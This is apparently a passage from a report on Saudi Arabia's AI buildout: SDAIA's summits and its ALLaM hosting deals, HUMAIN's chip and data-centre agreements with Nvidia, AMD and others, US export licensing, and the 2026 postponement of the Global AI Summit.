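SDAIA's *Global AI Summit 2024 continued to transform data and AI landscape* (2024) describes two arrangements for hosting its own model, ALLaM. Microsoft would make ALLaM generally available on Azure, its commercial cloud. SDAIA and IBM would host the model on Deem, the Saudi government's cloud, along with watsonx, IBM's platform for building and running AI systems. SDAIA published no terms on who would control each deployment, but the location of the computers suggests that Microsoft would control the one on Azure and the Saudi government the one on Deem.

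On Azure, ALLaM runs on Microsoft's machines, which makes it easy for foreign companies to try. But Microsoft controls their access to it there and has to obey US law. Microsoft's Saudi data centre region was not due to open to customers until late 2026, so ALLaM on Azure presumably began on servers abroad. SDAIA probably still owns the model and can offer it elsewhere, as the deal with IBM suggests.

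Deem gives the state much more control than Azure does. SDAIA runs it, so agencies can use ALLaM without sending their data to a foreign company's servers. They would still depend on IBM for watsonx and its updates, and on foreign suppliers for chips. But if IBM pulled out, SDAIA could in principle run ALLaM on Deem with other software, whereas Azure users would have to find another host if Microsoft stopped offering the model. Deem is therefore better for sensitive government work, even if Azure can reach more people.

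Microsoft's MoU also included a joint generative AI centre focused on Arabic models. In its closing release, SDAIA instead attributed a generative AI centre to IBM. SDAIA may have planned two centres or mixed up the companies.

### Training and doubts about payment

Training was the main subject of four of the six MoUs with companies that SDAIA described in its releases for the second and third days. Besides Huawei's, an agreement with the education company Pearson covered vocational qualifications and digital certificates. Dell would give Saudis practical experience with AI, and Oracle would run workshops and courses leading to professional certificates. None of the four included a target number of trainees, unlike Google Cloud's programme in 2022. The six MoUs are a small part of the 80 or more agreements, so the overall share for training could be quite different.

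SDAIA also signed an MoU with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to improve monitoring of AI incidents in the Middle East and track data in Arabic, according to SDAIA (2024). SDAIA and ICESCO, the Islamic world's educational and cultural organisation, presented a charter on AI ethics.

Some people doubted that the Saudi side would pay what it promised. Forbes had reported earlier in 2024 that some start-ups had not received funding promised to them as part of the kingdom's AI plans, according to Semafor, whose brief mention included no Saudi reply. But Peter Lillian, an engineer at Groq, which was doing business with Aramco at the time, told the New York Times, "They are just pouring money into AI." Groq's experience partly supports both views. Aramco backed the Dammam site and the first 19,000 LPUs were running within five months of the summit, but the much larger contract that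 followed ran late, if Peddie is right.

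## HUMAIN, US chip licences and the postponed fourth edition

Before 2025, foreign companies selling AI hardware had several possible Saudi customers. SDAIA wanted a bigger supercomputer, Aramco Digital was working with Groq, and the sovereign wealth fund PIF owned SCAI. In May 2025 PIF launched HUMAIN, which has since become the main buyer. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both HUMAIN and SDAIA.

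### What HUMAIN took over

HUMAIN absorbed SCAI and took on SDAIA's Arabic model, ALLaM. A joint press release from PIF and Aramco in November 2026 lists ALLaM among HUMAIN's own models but does not include the terms on which SDAIA handed it over.

The release announced that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49 per cent of HUMAIN, leaving PIF with 51 per cent. Aramco is paying SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and contributing "AI, compute, and digital assets", according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The deal began a year earlier as a non-binding term sheet, so at least one Saudi statement of intent on AI has led to a large payment. The release does not itemise the assets, so it is unclear whether they include Aramco's interest in the Groq site in Dammam. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, used to run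 Aramco Digital.

SDAIA seems to have kept its role as data regulator and its government cloud, and it still hosts the summit. It did not give up hardware entirely, since it renewed its plan for up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs in the same month that PIF launched HUMAIN. The split makes some sense, because a regulator that sold computing to the companies it regulates would have a conflict of interest. But SDAIA and HUMAIN share a chairman, so they are not really independent of each other.

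### Orders, frameworks and targets

HUMAIN wants 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, more than six times the 467 megawatts the communications ministry counted in the whole country in early 2026. Most of HUMAIN's announcements give a maximum or a plan, and the firm contracts are much smaller.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a first deal to send HUMAIN 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt data centre project, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia to send 18,000 AI GPUs*. The chips were GB300s, then Nvidia's newest. That November the two companies raised the figure to "up to 600,000" units over three years, according to Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval*. This plan includes data centres in the United States, and the companies did not say what share of the chips would go to Saudi Arabia.

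In October 2026, HUMAIN announced a smaller and more specific expansion of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a first phase of about 6,000 Blackwell chips and a second of roughly 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. The second phase depends on final agreements. HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets.

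An unnamed US customer would take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That would bring in revenue and further HUMAIN's aim of becoming an exporter of computing. It would do less for sovereign AI, because an American company would use most of the new chips.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, said in May 2025 that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of computing over five years. In November they planned a joint venture with Cisco, which makes networking equipment. The venture would start with a 100-megawatt project, according to The American Bazaar, which also reported a plan for a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

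In May 2025, Amazon and HUMAIN announced an "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion, on top of the Saudi cloud region that Amazon was already building. Qualcomm signed an MoU with HUMAIN the same month, and in October 2025 the two companies set a target of 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's inference hardware, starting in 2026. Both deals are frameworks, and outsiders cannot tell from a target in megawatts how many chips HUMAIN has to buy or what happens if it buys fewer.

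Construction contracts and loans are better evidence of what HUMAIN will build. Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, has a data centre contract that grew from 50 to 250 megawatts and is worth more than SAR 8.77 billion ($2.3 billion), according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius may take up to 50 of those 100 megawatts, arriving in stages from the end of 2027.

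On 8 November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender, agreed to lend HUMAIN up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). As Nexithon Technologies explains, the money comes in two loans:

- up to SAR 1.1 billion for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts;
- up to SAR 1.4 billion for substations, power lines and grid connections, enough for up to 1 gigawatt of future computing.

The loans followed a non-binding framework for up to SAR 4.5 billion that the two sides signed in January. Within ten months, loan agreements covered a little over half of that amount, but neither side has disclosed how much HUMAIN has borrowed.

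Paying for the grid first makes sense because substations take a long time to build and chips go out of date quickly. But the GPU loan covers less than 1 per cent of the 3-gigawatt target. At the same cost per megawatt, chips for the whole target would cost about SAR 132 billion ($35 billion), or 13 times Aramco's cash contribution. HUMAIN could pay much less than that, since prices may change and some tenants may bring their own chips. Even so, it would need many more customers and far more money than it has announced.

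### The licence for 35,000 chips

HUMAIN also needed permission from the US government. Shortly before Huang's announcement in May 2025, it had dropped planned worldwide limits on AI chip exports, but the licence requirement from 2023 still applied to Saudi Arabia.

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised HUMAIN and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The wording is ambiguous, but this apparently means 35,000 each. The word "equivalent" suggests that HUMAIN could use some of its allowance for other chips, such as AMD's.

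Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not list these requirements, and said only that its export control bureau was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo that supports the exports, called for the department to publish the rules. It recommended clear standards for site security, cybersecurity and keeping technology out of restricted countries. It also recommended a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because chips lose value during delays.

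The security case for the sale is that the United States competes with China partly on how much computing power it and its partners have. On this view, data centres in the Gulf add to the American side's total, let US companies serve Asia and Africa, and tie the region to American technology. Refusing the sale might send the business to China. SenseTime's Saudi cluster shows that a Chinese alternative exists, though the cluster's size is unknown.

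The argument against such exports is that American technology could reach China through the Gulf. Washington had previously opposed them for this reason, The American Bazaar noted. Someone could ship the chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent time on them remotely. HUMAIN can expect questions about this because of SCAI's venture with SenseTime.

Good enough inspections and checks on customers could answer much of this objection, but outsiders can't judge them while the conditions remain secret. This first approval was fairly small, however. The Middle East Institute estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. According to the memo, the approval mattered mainly as a precedent for much larger ones.

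HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips and the 27,000 it announced in October 2026 add up to 45,000, which is 10,000 over the limit. The two plans may overlap, or the US customer may get its own licence. Otherwise, HUMAIN will have to go back to the Commerce Department for further approval.

In July 2026 the department let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, get advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The change did not ease access for HUMAIN's sites in Saudi Arabia.

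Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reported another change in mid-November, probably the rule that the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, that rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It directly addresses the worry about rented chips and gives HUMAIN a strong reason not to take on large Chinese tenants.

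### What was running by late 2026

AMD's chips were the first from HUMAIN's big 2025 deals to be publicly confirmed as running. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced that systems with AMD's MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

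Nvidia's progress is harder to follow. In October 2026 HUMAIN said it would begin deploying Blackwell Ultra chips in the fourth quarter. The 18,000 GB300s that Huang had announced almost a year and a half earlier belong to that family, so most of them were probably not yet in use. HUMAIN may have been talking only about its newest order, though.

Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported in August that Amazon's cloud region would launch before the end of the year. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gave the launch date as December and the investment as $5.3 billion. Saudi customers will be able to keep their data in the country, but Amazon will run the region, as Microsoft will run its own.

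### Where the deals were announced

SDAIA's summit is one of several events where such deals are announced. Others include LEAP, the US-Saudi investment forums of 2025 and the Future Investment Initiative (FII), a state-backed event for financiers. The forums accompanied President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May and the crown prince's visit to Washington in November.

| Date | Announcement | Event |
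|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Amazon's $5.3 billion cloud region | LEAP |
| March 2024 | Aramco Digital's first MoU with Groq | LEAP |
| September 2024 | SDAIA's plan for over 5,000 Nvidia GPUs | Global AI Summit |
| September 2024 | Groq's data centre with Aramco Digital | Global AI Summit |
| February 2025 | $1.5 billion commitment for more Groq chips | LEAP |
| May 2025 | HUMAIN's 18,000 Nvidia chips | Saudi-US Investment Forum, Riyadh |
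| October 2025 | HUMAIN's 200-megawatt target with Qualcomm | Around the FII |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia units, the AMD-Cisco venture and the xAI plan | Around the US-Saudi Investment Forum, Washington |
| January 2026 | Framework for infrastructure loans to HUMAIN | Davos |
| August 2026 | First AMD systems live, with up to 250 megawatts more planned | LEAP |

This pattern is partly due to timing, because SDAIA held no summit in 2025 that could have hosted that year's deals. Unlike SDAIA, the investment forums could also offer the presence of the US government, which issues the licences. The Commerce Department approved HUMAIN's chips on the day of the Washington forum, where the two countries' companies and officials signed agreements worth over $260 billion, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain secures approval for Nvidia's high-end AI chips* (2025). Much of that total was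 unrelated to chips.

Aramco Digital and SDAIA made the main hardware announcements at the 2024 summit, but HUMAIN now buys most of the hardware. It can choose where to announce its deals, and in 2026 it made its AMD announcement at LEAP.

That leaves SDAIA's summit with government software, training, and rules and ethics, unless HUMAIN brings some of its deals there. SDAIA already emphasised this kind of work in its publicity. When it announced the fourth edition, the past result it singled out was a Riyadh research centre on AI ethics affiliated with UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). SDAIA also promised new "strategic agreements" in that announcement, so it had not given up on signings.

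### The postponed fourth edition

SDAIA made that announcement in November 2025 and set the dates for 15 to 17 September 2026. This time HUMAIN was a partner in organising the summit, according to Leaders MENA's *GAIN Unveils 4th Edition Vision in Barcelona Ahead of Riyadh Summit* (2026). In early March 2026 the organisers promoted the event from their own pavilion at MWC, the mobile technology fair in Barcelona. HUMAIN's role gave companies that wanted to sell chips to the kingdom a good reason to attend.

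On 6 August, less than six weeks before the summit was due to open, SDAIA postponed it to 7–9 September 2027. According to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), SDAIA said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so quickly. SDAIA added that the extra time would help the summit produce meaningful results. It did not name the partners or say what they wanted to change, and there seems to be no independent account of the decision.

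Other technology events in Riyadh remained scheduled. LEAP opened at the end of August. SDAIA itself was the Saudi host of a UNESCO forum on AI ethics from 14 to 17 September, dates that included all three days originally set for the summit. Arab News' *Global technology leaders to gather in Riyadh for UNESCO AI ethics forum* (2026) reported the plans five days after the summit's postponement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that delegations were arriving on the opening day.

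Security then got much worse when Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, struck targets across Saudi Arabia, including Aramco's headquarters and Riyadh's international airport, where at least 18 people died. On 19 October the FII's organisers postponed their conference, planned for the following week, according to Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026) in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*. Four days later, Arab News reported that the UN World Data Forum and the Saudi Statistics Forum would also wait until 2027, in *Saudi Arabia postpones UN World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (2026).

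The FII's organisers said they wanted to ensure the scale and quality participants expected, while Arab News' *Future Investment Initiative sets new dates for postponed 10th edition* (2026) pointed to security risks and travel disruption across the region. When SDAIA moved its own summit in August, it did not cite the war. The FII's new dates are 25 to 28 October 2027, so HUMAIN and its suppliers can choose between two large conferences in Riyadh within about seven weeks.
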